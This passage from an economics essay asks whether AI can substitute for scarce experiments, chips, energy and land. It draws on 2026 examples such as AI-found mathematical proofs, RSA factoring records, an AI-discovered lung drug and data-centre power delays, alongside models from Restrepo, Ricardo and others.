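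From this he predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. He doubts that a century's progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to follow others and researchers can't get all of them right the first time. He says the tenfold figure is a guess. The CRISPR evidence supports the view that people overlook valuable ideas, but it gives little indication of how many such ideas remain or how long it would take to test them.

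Critics have attacked Amodei's forecast from both directions. Some readers objected that he assumes AI will stop improving when it is only modestly better than the best people. Much more capable systems could greatly expand energy production, build far better computers, and use robots or molecular machines to run experiments faster. Amodei writes in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that the gains will be smaller than people imagine because intelligence has diminishing returns. This largely assumes what the critics dispute. Greater intelligence would not change physical laws or make chaotic weather predictable a year ahead, but nobody knows how quickly a sufficiently ingenious laboratory could test a drug. Amodei's forecast is also partly about what ought to happen, since he assumes that well-behaved AI would respect laws and avoid disrupting society.

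Tyler Cowen made the opposite criticism in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, writing that human imperfections and existing laws and institutions will slow progress more than Amodei expects. The two criticisms are compatible, because laboratories could move faster than Amodei predicts while hospitals, regulators and patients move more slowly.

### Mathematics, code-breaking and a lung drug

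Three results from the autumn of 2026 offer a rough check on this reasoning. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of mathematical results, which solved or made progress on hundreds of open problems. The company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. Nearly all the results came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt. The model worked very fast, though it produced some of the results before the day of publication. In September, OpenAI had said that a model resolved more than 100 long-standing problems during less than a month of training, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

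Mathematics requires almost nothing besides thought, which for an AI system means chips and electricity, and checking an answer requires little more. OpenAI's model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for almost 90 years. Putting the proof into a form that a computer could check, and then checking it, took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. But the work needed a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars in computing.

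Mistakes also surface quickly. The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one had invalidated two others, and it revised 14 more.

Mathematicians' time remains scarce. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty of the manuscripts in his field and thought seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects the community to need time to accept the results. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct before anyone has read it, but people still have to read it to understand it or decide whether it matters.

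The code-breaking records needed more hardware. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to make a very large number. In 2020, a French and American team factored an 829-bit number using 2,700 core-years of computing, spread over tens of thousands of machines and a few months (*New record set for cryptographic challenge*, 2020). On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number in about two weeks.

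Lu used an existing method. He took CADO-NFS, the free software the earlier team had used, and moved its heaviest calculations to graphics chips. The company's Devin agents helped write and tune the code and organise the runs, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). The work took about 4,900 GPU-days, which Lu valued at roughly $414,000. More than three-quarters of that went on sieving, the long search for numerical relations used to calculate the factors. Lu estimated that he had made this step ten times cheaper than the best publicly known version.

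Later that month, Steve Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number using Claude and up to 2,048 high-end chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has "Heard This From A Few People"* (2026). PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that the agents ran the calculations on machines that would otherwise have been idle. Good software therefore saved computing both by needing less of it for each step and by using idle capacity.

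Both savings have limits. People can use idle machines only if their employer or supplier owns the machines and gives them access. Both engineers worked for AI companies, and someone else with the same code would have had to rent the chips.

The computing saved is also tiny compared with what breaking everyday encryption would require. By the standard formula for this factoring method, factoring a 2,048-bit number, the size in everyday use, takes roughly 35 billion times as much computing as factoring an 896-bit one. Cutting the method's computing tenfold would still leave a factor of about 3.5 billion, so an attacker would need to invent a new method.

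The lung drug is the slowest of the three cases. Rentosertib is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which progressively scars the lungs. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), AI systems designed the molecule and identified the protein it acts on, which nobody had previously linked to fibrosis. In September 2026 the company gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that comes before a request for approval. The trial's lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if conditions are favourable (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

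Doctors plan to test a drug discovered by AI in 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, comparing how fast their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. In an earlier trial with 71 patients, the group on the highest daily dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while the placebo group lost 20. These results are encouraging, but each group was small and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts years. Doctors must observe patients for a year to learn whether the drug slows their decline over that period, and greater intelligence can't shorten the wait.

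But the year of treatment is only a quarter to a third of the expected wait. Much of the rest is spent finding patients, analysing the results and obtaining approval, all of which AI could plausibly shorten. Even if AI removed all these delays, each patient's treatment would still take a year, which is close to the one-year total that Amodei considers realistic for drugs that work very well. If trials were not required, patients could buy the drug sooner, but they would not know whether it helped them.

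How easily an answer can be checked explains the differences between these cases better than difficulty does, since people failed to solve the Navier–Stokes problem for far longer than most drug projects last. A computer can check a proof in hours, and anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying two numbers. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* describes how research can work when answers are this easy to check: people choose problems with verifiable answers, models search a huge range of ideas, and proof software checks what they find. No software can yet check a proposed drug in this way.

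The amount of each input already available matters too. An AI company can try 4,000 problems at once because it has enough chips, and Lu and Weis could work quickly because spare machines were available. Insilico could design thousands more molecules at little cost, but each one that reached Phase 3 would need hundreds of willing patients, and some diseases have few. Having more drugs to test would make those patients, and the hospitals that treat them, scarcer than they are now.

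Medicine could become more like mathematics if researchers could predict a drug's effects from cells or simulations well enough to run fewer trials. Amodei hopes for this, and it would truly replace some of the evidence that patients now provide. But researchers would first have to check the predictions against what happens to real patients, which would take the same months and years that the predictions are meant to save.

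## Can intelligence replace machines, factories and computer chips?

Good software can help the Utrecht founder's press make more panels, but it can't replace the press. Production almost always needs machines. However, if intelligence can help people build them faster, a shortage of presses or chips may not last long.

### When compute can do every job

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do any work that people do, provided it gets enough compute. For each kind of work, the amount done is:

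X = L + Q/α

L is the work people do, Q is the compute firms use for that work, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo assumes α is always finite, though it may be small for translating a letter and enormous for comforting a patient. He argues that enough compute would make up for the missing human touch, for example by giving each patient a therapist who knows them perfectly and never tires. Some people might still insist on a human at any price, and the assumption would fail for the work they want done.

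Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if continued economic growth requires either more of it or an unlimited rise in its value. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure. He calls other work supplementary because the economy can grow while the quantity of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. He suggests crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics as examples.

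Suppose only people maintained power lines while compute did everything else. As compute grew, the economy would have more of everything except maintenance, so an hour of maintenance would become increasingly valuable. A fixed amount of compute could replace that hour, so eventually the hour would be worth more than anything else that amount of compute could produce, and firms would use compute for maintenance too. The same happens with every other bottleneck. Supplementary work may stay with people because it never becomes valuable enough to justify the compute.

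This seems to contradict the theory of comparative advantage, under which people and machines would each specialise in what they do relatively well. Restrepo answers that the theory doesn't require both sides to specialise. When a very large country trades with a small one, the large country usually has to produce both goods. In this comparison, the stock of compute is the large country.

In a small example, an economy has 100 workers, who can each do one unit of design or one unit of care. Its output is the square root of design × care. It takes 1 unit of compute to replace a unit of design and 4 to replace a unit of care.

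| Compute | Design | Care | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, by people | 50, by people | 50 |
| 100 | 100, by compute | 100, by people | 100 |
| 400 | 400, by compute | 100, by people | 200 |
| 1,600 | 1,000, by compute | 250, of which people do 100 | 500 |
| 6,400 | 3,400, by compute | 850, of which people do 100 | 1,700 |

Raising compute from 100 to 400 units only doubles output, because the number of carers stays at 100. Beyond 400, compute does some of the caring too, and each worker is worth the 4 units of compute they save. Output is then (compute + 400)/4, where the workers' contribution is fixed. Quadrupling compute from 1,600 to 6,400 raises output 3.4-fold, and each further quadrupling comes closer to a fourfold rise. Pay per worker stops rising at 1, twice its level without AI, so nearly all further income goes to the owners of compute.

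Restrepo concludes that compute replaces labour as the bottleneck. In the long run, there are no essential tasks that only people can do, and output grows as fast as compute. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster than compute. For example, if compute grew 20% a year and each doubling of technology made further progress four times harder, output would grow 30% a year. Growth would stay at that rate and speed up only if compute grew faster.

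The model assumes that compute grows and doesn't explain where it comes from. When AI does physical work, Restrepo counts energy as part of compute and assumes that robots and other machines are available as needed. As with Jones and Tonetti's simulations, we can therefore learn about labour from the model, but little about the bottlenecks that would remain. Restrepo acknowledges that other finite resources would undermine his result that total wages rise, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

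### If physical work costs far more to automate

Algebra is easy for computers and picking up a cup is hard, while the reverse is true for people. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) adds the paradox to Restrepo's model by assuming that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as replacing an hour of cognitive work.

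In Bara's numerical example, compute grows about 22% a year from its 2025 level. There is enough to automate all cognitive work after 11.5 years and all physical work after about 92. Between those dates, labour keeps about half of all income. If machines could never do some essential physical job, labour would keep that share permanently.

These dates are a rough calibration, not a forecast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. At that rate, the two dates in the same example would arrive after 2.4 and 19 years. But Bara's economy has only half a million full-time workers. With a workforce of 3.5 billion, both dates would come 44 years later at his growth rate, or about nine years later at Epoch AI's. His more durable point is that a high but finite cost only delays automation, as in Restrepo's original model, while an infinite cost prevents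 it. The calculation counts only computing, but a robot's hands and motors may be harder to supply than its chips.

### AI research as a test case

AI companies need thinking to come up with research ideas and chips to test them. If thinking can replace chips, AI systems that do research could improve themselves rapidly without anyone building another data centre. But if every good idea needs a large experiment, they would soon run short of chips.

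In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined staff and research computing between 2014 and 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which would make computing and researchers strong substitutes.

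They then repeated the calculation with experiments in place of raw computing. A technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers want to test it at close to the scale of the company's best model. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper, but training the best model takes 100 times as much of it. A full-scale experiment then costs ten times as much as before. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies' spending still shifted away from wages. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

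It isn't clear which version is right. Full-scale experiments are closer to what researchers need, but smaller ones are also informative, and good judgement about which small experiments to trust would save a lot of computing. The data don't resolve this either. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations and no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments never changed.

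Both authors also contributed to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. It cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is far from the one-to-three ratio in the earlier paper, though the error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant.

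Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI research already speeds itself up. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which makes research more productive, which leads to better algorithms. For progress to accelerate without more chips or people, each gain must lead to a larger one. They calculate that this would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9% since coding agents appeared, about 60% of what is needed. They say this figure has been rising but could fall again if computing power for experiments runs short.

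Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that an intelligence explosion requires AI both to take on more research tasks and to do each task with less computing. Efficiency gains alone would leave progress limited by the tasks that still need people, while learning new tasks alone would force companies to spread the same chips over more work. On his central estimates, AI is learning new tasks more than three times as fast as necessary, but its efficiency is improving barely fast enough.

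Progress accelerated in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He stresses that this isn't a probability, since he chose the inputs to cover the range of published estimates. He also leaves out computing for experiments, so his model tests whether AI can take over from human researchers on a fixed stock of chips, but not whether more research can make up for a lack of experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on that second question.

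### The chip market in 2026

AI companies' heavy spending on chips is some evidence that they don't expect machine intelligence to replace chips soon. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 on data centres, chips, power and cooling, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to the writer Joan Westenberg. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Much of this spending pays for serving customers, so it is only indirect evidence about the need for chips in research.

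Supply has grown quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. The total computing power of the chips that Broadcom makes with Google and ships doubled in one quarter. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and better designs accounted for the rest.

Even so, chips became more expensive to rent for most of the year. Older chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, but rents rose for Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. A one-year contract went from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reported that by October 2026 the price had risen 60% in a year. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than in January, according to figures from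 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

Meanwhile, AI output got cheaper. If the rent on a chip rises 60% in a year while the cost of a given piece of work falls 13-fold, as Roodman and Bye estimated, an hour on that chip must produce about 21 times as much work. Better software therefore replaced chips in the sense that each task needs far fewer of them. But it also made each chip more useful, and people found so many new tasks, especially for AI agents that call a model hundreds of times, that total demand for chips rose.

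Companies had to ration computing as a result. OpenAI closed its video app Sora partly to free computing capacity for coding and business products, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer, and Hindustan Times reports that he left for OpenAI shortly after telling a team that Google had cut its computing allocation. In Restrepo's terms, compute was scarce enough that firms left some feasible work undone because the chips were worth more in other uses. Restrepo expects automation to proceed gradually when compute is this scarce. If compute were plentiful and only a better algorithm were missing, a breakthrough could automate a job almost at once.

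Making and running more chips takes more power, grid connections, memory and chipmaking capacity, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) lists as the limits on supply. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay scarce through 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*. One Nvidia workstation chip that launched at about $8,565 in March 2025 now lists at $16,000.

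The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of AI chips in November 2026. An executive at one AI service provider said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30–40% within weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary of that report. Hourly rents for Nvidia's B200 chip fell less, by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. Some AI companies had rented more capacity than they could use and were trying to pass on the excess.

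It is too early to call this the end of the shortage. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* cites a TechCrunch article in which three price trackers found rents fairly stable, so some companies may just have rented chips they didn't need while others were short of them. According to the same article, spending on AI had stalled because use was no longer growing enough to offset falling prices. Under either explanation, more chips can be made, so high rents encourage companies to order more, and enough new supply can bring rents down within a few years.

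### Robots that build robots

Even when high prices encourage investment, people still have to build, install and operate the machines. An economy that doubles its machines but not its workers soon has machines that nobody can operate. If robots could do all the work in mines, in factories and on building sites, including making more robots, the number of workers would no longer limit production. Doubling the robots and factories could then double output, including the output of new robots and factories.

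Cunningham and colleagues include a related loop in their model. More capable AI raises output, part of that output pays for more computing, and the computing makes AI more capable. If the effect is strong enough, growth accelerates even without better algorithms. They left this loop out of their calibration, partly because they expect it to be slower than the one in AI research.

How fast such an industry could double depends mainly on how much it produces relative to the cost of its machines and buildings, and on how long new ones take to build. In rich countries, machines and buildings are worth roughly three times a year's output. Suppose robots do all the work, everything they make goes into expanding the industry, and nothing wears out. The growth rate g then satisfies g = a × e^(−gT), where a is yearly output divided by the cost of the existing machines and buildings, and T is the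 building time in years. The delay slows growth because the industry was smaller when it began building the factories that open today.

| Yearly output relative to the cost of the stock | Doubling time if building is instant | If it takes six months | If it takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third, as in rich countries now | 2.1 years | 2.4 years | 3.2 years |
| Ten times as much | 2.5 months | 5.4 months | 11 months |

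These illustrative doubling times are optimistic, because real machines wear out and people would want to consume some of the output. But even the slowest implies growth of about 24% a year, which would raise output almost ninefold in ten years and is far faster than any large economy has sustained. The two years it takes to build a factory are therefore not enough reason to dismiss the idea.

Construction time limits how much intelligence can add. With a two-year construction delay, making the industry ten times as productive shortens its doubling time only about 3.5-fold. AI could plan sites better and robots could work through the night, but concrete still has to harden and new equipment still needs testing. Some of the delay has non-technical causes, such as local opposition to data centres.

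Supply chains are a more serious obstacle, because the calculation assumes that the industry can make everything it needs. Suppose robots make 95% of their own parts by value but depend on outside suppliers for the rest, and those suppliers expand by 10% a year. Once any stockpile runs out, the whole industry can grow by only 10% a year, doubling about every seven years. The supply of memory chips already limits the production of AI hardware in this way. A fast-growing industry would have a strong incentive to make the scarce part itself or change its designs to avoid needing it, and clever engineering would help with both. But it would have to do this for thousands of parts and the specialised equipment used to make them, and no existing factory comes close to making all of its own equipment.

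The AI chip industry's nine-month doubling time is faster than anything in the first row of the table, but the industry has grown this fast by drawing workers, money, electricity and factory space away from the rest of the economy. If the four companies' spending kept growing at its 2026 rate, it would reach about $10 trillion in 2031, nearly a third of the current American economy. Well before then, computing could keep growing at this pace only if chips continued to improve very quickly or the industries that supply it began to grow much faster. Robots might eventually make such growth possible, but mines, chip plants and power stations would all have to expand together.

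## Can intelligence relieve a shortage of energy?

Once a factory or power station is running, the energy it needs is nearly fixed. The size and insulation of the Utrecht founder's ovens determine most of the energy they use. When she replaces them in fifteen years, she could buy ovens that need far less, provided someone has designed them by then. Saving energy is therefore hard in the short run but much easier over decades.

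### What the oil shocks revealed

*Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) measured both effects in American data going back to 1949. It estimated the elasticity of substitution between fossil energy and a bundle of capital and labour at 0.054 with one statistical method and 0.005 with another. Even at the higher value, doubling the relative price of energy would cut its use relative to the bundle by less than 4%. The main evidence is that energy's share of income rose and fell almost in step with fuel prices, which would not have happened if firms could have quickly switched to something else.

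Over longer periods, invention made a large difference. Energy-saving technology improved by 0.1% a year until the first oil shock in 1973, and by 2.54% a year afterwards. Over twenty years, the first rate reduces the energy needed for a given output by 2%, and the second by 39%. Progress in the use of capital and labour slowed at about the same time, which suggests that inventors had shifted their effort to saving energy. Hassler and colleagues found the same break, somewhat weaker, within manufacturing, which suggests that a shift from manufacturing to services does not fully explain the pattern.

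They project that fossil energy's share of income will eventually settle at about 7%, up from around 3% in 1949. Without inventions aimed at saving energy, the share would approach 100%. The 7% is less certain than the short-run elasticity, because other interpretations of the same data imply that saving energy is harder. The model also leaves out new energy sources and assumes a fixed amount of research, so faster progress on energy means slower progress elsewhere. Cheap machine intelligence could increase that amount, but it would not remove the need to replace old equipment, which is why AI companies are short of power now.

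### What delays data centres in 2026

The largest AI sites use as much power as a city. The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 gigawatts (GW) at its peak, as much as 313,000 typical American family homes, according to *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026). By September, its developers had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a capacity of 618 megawatts (MW), according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) reports that NERC, the North American grid reliability body, links a single campus in Indiana to a rise in peak demand from 2.8 GW to over 7 GW.

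Gillett argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres and that the difficulty is getting it to them. A data centre takes one to two years to build, but most of what it needs to receive power takes longer.

| What the site needs | Typical wait | Type of limit | What intelligence could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | 2–3 years | Physical | Design and factory scheduling |
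| Gas turbines | About 5 years | Physical | Little until manufacturers expand |
| Grid connection | 5–10 years in many places | Both | Engineering studies, the search for spare capacity |
| New power plant or storage (US) | Over 4 years from connection request to operation | Both | Engineering studies, plant design |
| New transmission lines (Northern Virginia) | 8 years or more | Both | Route planning, permit applications |
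| Political and local consent | Months, or indefinitely | Permission | Preparing the case, but not the decision |

The first three waits come from the International Energy Agency's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). The next two come from TechTarget's *Power-constrained data architecture curbing AI ambitions*, which takes the power-plant figure from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

Queues to connect to the grid reflect both physical limits and limits of permission. At the end of 2024, large customers had asked ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, for 63 GW. By June 2026, requests had reached 474 GW, more than five times the grid's record peak demand (McEntush, 2026, *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait*). Many of these projects will never be built, because developers apply at several sites at once and often have no customer yet. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September,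 it put 66.4 GW in its top tier and excluded 302.2 GW from its first group study (National Law Review, *Texas Large Loads*).

AI could speed up the studies that show whether the grid can carry a new load. It could also lengthen the queue for grid connections by making applications cheaper to write. But Texas now requires applicants to pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, accept being cut off in an emergency and prove that they control a site.

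Officials can also stop projects that have everything else they need. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections and said that none could move forward until it was finished (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). ERCOT stopped letting data centres of 75 MW or more switch on, and in September Abbott halted their environmental permits. The state resumed issuing permits on 16 November, but as of 28 November National Law Review had found no public sign that the grid pause had ended.

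Abbott lost his re-election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the state passes new laws. Both Democrats and Republicans had opposed data centres over pollution, water and the stability of the grid, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Better engineering, such as cooling that needs less water, could meet some of these objections, but residents might still oppose the data centres.

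Refusing permission can also prolong a physical shortage. Two senior Texas politicians asked regulators to reject $33 billion of high-voltage lines that could have supplied data centres and the oil industry, according to E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*.

Intelligence can probably help soonest by making better use of the existing grid. The IEA cites a study in which the largest operators' data centres used on average 75% of their connected capacity, and smaller shared sites used 57%. *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (2026) studies how much more computing a grid could host if data centres moved some of their work to other times. Texas regulators have approved a 760 MW campus beside a gas plant on condition that the campus can cut its power use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes. Idle chips are expensive,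 so operators are more likely to accept such terms in return for an earlier connection than for a payment.

Other developers plan to generate their own power from gas. A turbine is available for only 85–95% of the year, so the IEA calculates that a 1 GW data centre needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines to match the grid's reliability. These developers have to wait for turbines instead of a grid connection. Turbine makers are as cautious about expanding as transformer makers, and most are adding capacity only within their existing factories.

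### What AI saves and what it uses

AI's clearest energy savings so far have been in its own operations, though some optimists expect enough intelligence to make energy nearly free. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reported a 33-fold drop in energy per text prompt in the year to May 2025. Leading AI chips do 30–40% more work per watt each year. Moving from an older data centre to one of the best can cut total electricity use by about a quarter, mainly through better cooling.

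Yet data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, and AI-focused ones used 50% more. If the energy per task fell tenfold in the same year, the AI-focused centres did about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of constant difficulty. The IEA expects electricity use by all data centres to rise from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity.

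AI could save more than this in the rest of the economy. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that wide use of existing applications in transport, industry and buildings could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035, about 3% of final energy consumption. The full report puts the saving at 13.5 exajoules, or 3,750 TWh, an eighth of which would offset the expected growth in data centres' consumption to 2030. The comparison is rough because much of the saving would be fuel for vehicles and furnaces, which would not relieve an overloaded substation.

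Most of these savings have not happened yet. Software now adjusts heating and cooling in 250,000 buildings across eight European countries and can reduce demand by 2 GW when the grid is under strain, which is more than the Abilene campus will draw. However, the IEA describes most successes so far as individual cases. Energy companies name a lack of digital skills as their biggest obstacle. Many regulated utilities also earn a return on the equipment they buy, so they have a reason to prefer building a new power line over using software that would make it unnecessary.

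Faster economic growth could cancel the savings. The IEA estimates that growth caused by AI would raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, a range that includes the 3% that AI might save. On these figures, AI could slightly raise or lower total energy use, but it would not make energy abundant.

New power sources could change this, and AI is already helping to find them. At one American laboratory, it predicted the properties of possible battery materials 1,500 times faster than the usual calculations. But AI companies' money may matter more than their models. By the end of 2025, the companies had signed agreements covering 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, though the agreements have no firm financing yet and the IEA does not expect the first reactors until around 2030.

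### How greater efficiency can increase demand

When a service needs less energy, it usually becomes cheaper, and people use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect. If the rebound is large enough to raise total energy use, they call it the Jevons paradox.

Suppose an AI company performs a million tasks a day, each using 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh), for a total of 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). Better software halves the electricity and chip time needed per task, and the price of a task halves too. If customers buy about 1.5% more tasks for every 1% fall in price, they will buy 2.83 million a day (2^1.5 million). At 0.5 kWh each, these tasks use 1,414 MWh, 41% more than before.

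| What improves | Price per task | Extra tasks per 1% price fall | Tasks per day | Electricity per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unchanged | – | 1.00 million | 1,000 MWh |
| Software | Halves | 1.5% | 2.83 million | 1,414 MWh |
| Software | Halves | 0.5% | 1.41 million | 707 MWh |
| Only electricity use, 10% of the price | Falls 5% | 1.5% | 1.08 million | 540 MWh |

The last row shows why better software and better cooling can have opposite effects. Software that finishes sooner saves expensive chip time as well as power, so it can cut the price a lot. Better cooling saves only electricity, a small part of the cost of AI, so the price barely changes for customers and most of the electricity saving remains.

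Efficiency has also helped to make new uses of AI affordable, and these add to the rebound. Ten billion text queries a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use less than 1% of the electricity that data centres consume now. But according to the IEA, making videos or running agents that work through many steps can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer.

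Rebound can't raise electricity use at a site that already uses its whole grid connection. Doubling efficiency there doubles the amount of AI work done with the same electricity, which may make the connection more valuable to whoever holds it.

### Who gains from the shortage

AI companies can pay far more for power than a panel factory can. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced AI data centre, including its chips, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Spread over six years, the midpoint of $45,000 is $7,500 a year. At three-quarters of full use, electricity adds about $390 a year at $60 per MWh, a price that large users can get in Texas. At $200 per MWh, a plausible price for power from less reliable on-site turbines, it adds about $1,310. More than tripling the electricity price raises the total cost by only about 12%. Leaving the chips idle for a year while waiting for a cheaper connection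 would cost much more.

Between December 2022 and January 2026, the stock market value of American utilities in areas with many data centres rose by only about 38%, while the S&P 500 index of large companies rose by more than 70%. Regulators limit what many utilities can earn. Makers of gas turbines and grid equipment did much better, although the IEA notes that demand from other industries also helped them.

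Owners of existing power plants can earn more without building anything. PJM, the grid operator whose area includes Virginia's main data-centre cluster, holds auctions that pay plants to be available in future years. Prices reached the legal maximum in successive auctions, and PJM's independent monitor named expected demand from data centres as a key reason. Owners of plants that would have stayed open anyway receive the extra payment as economic rent.

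A power plant's grid connection and the land beside the plant can also be valuable, but regulators affect how much their owner can earn from them. Amazon bought a campus next to Talen's Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Federal regulators then rejected Talen's request to send the campus more power directly, after other utilities argued that this would let the campus avoid grid fees. Under the revised deal, Amazon pays for delivery like any other customer, according to McEntush.

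Places with plentiful energy can attract data centres or charge them more. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that American companies are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of their oil, not their workers. Planned projects in the Middle East total almost 10 GW. In Canada, the public utility Hydro-Québec has proposed charging data centres above 5 MW about twice what large customers pay now, which would give the utility much of the rent. Hosts also take on risks, since combatants have already attacked data centres in conflict zones.

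Trammell doubts that energy wealth will let poor countries catch up, because natural resources earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own much of what poor countries have. This limits what resource owners can earn as a group, but a small state could still become very rich from a fraction of it. How long such gains last depends on how quickly buyers can adapt. In *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021), Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson model a world in which resource prices swing widely from year to year, but resource owners' share of income stays fairly stable over the long run. An energy-rich state can therefore bargain hardest while AI companies have chips ready to install and no other place to power them.

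## Can intelligence make land less scarce?

People can build more power stations, given time and money, but they can't make more land beside Utrecht's railway station. Two nineteenth-century writers concluded that landowners would collect much of the gains from progress because the supply of land is fixed.

David Ricardo explained in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) why land earns rent. Suppose the same work and equipment yield 100 sacks of grain on the best fields, 90 on the next best and 80 on the poorest. While the best fields are plentiful, nobody pays to use them. Once people also need grain from the 90-sack fields, a farmer will pay up to 10 sacks to use one of the best fields. Once they need the 80-sack fields too, he will pay up to 20. Ricardo expected a growing population to push farming onto ever poorer land and so keep raising rents. He also saw that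 better farming could lower rents for a while, because farmers could give up the poorest fields.

Henry George, an American journalist, went further in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). He argued that labour-saving machines raise rents even if the population stays the same, because people use the saved labour to produce more, which takes more land. If machines eventually did all the work, he wrote, wages and interest would disappear and all income would go to rent. His remedy was a tax on land values, which *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reconsiders for economies that depend on AI.

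### Farmland became cheaper to do without, but cities did not

Ricardo described his own time well. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, capital was mostly land, according to *Capital is Back* (Piketty and Zucman, 2013). Farmland then lost most of its importance, but the change was slow to begin. *The declining importance of natural resources* (Johnson, 2002) points out that American grain yields were the same in 1940 as in 1800, while output per farm worker had been rising since the early nineteenth century. American farmers had plenty of land and few workers, so they had more reason to save labour than land.

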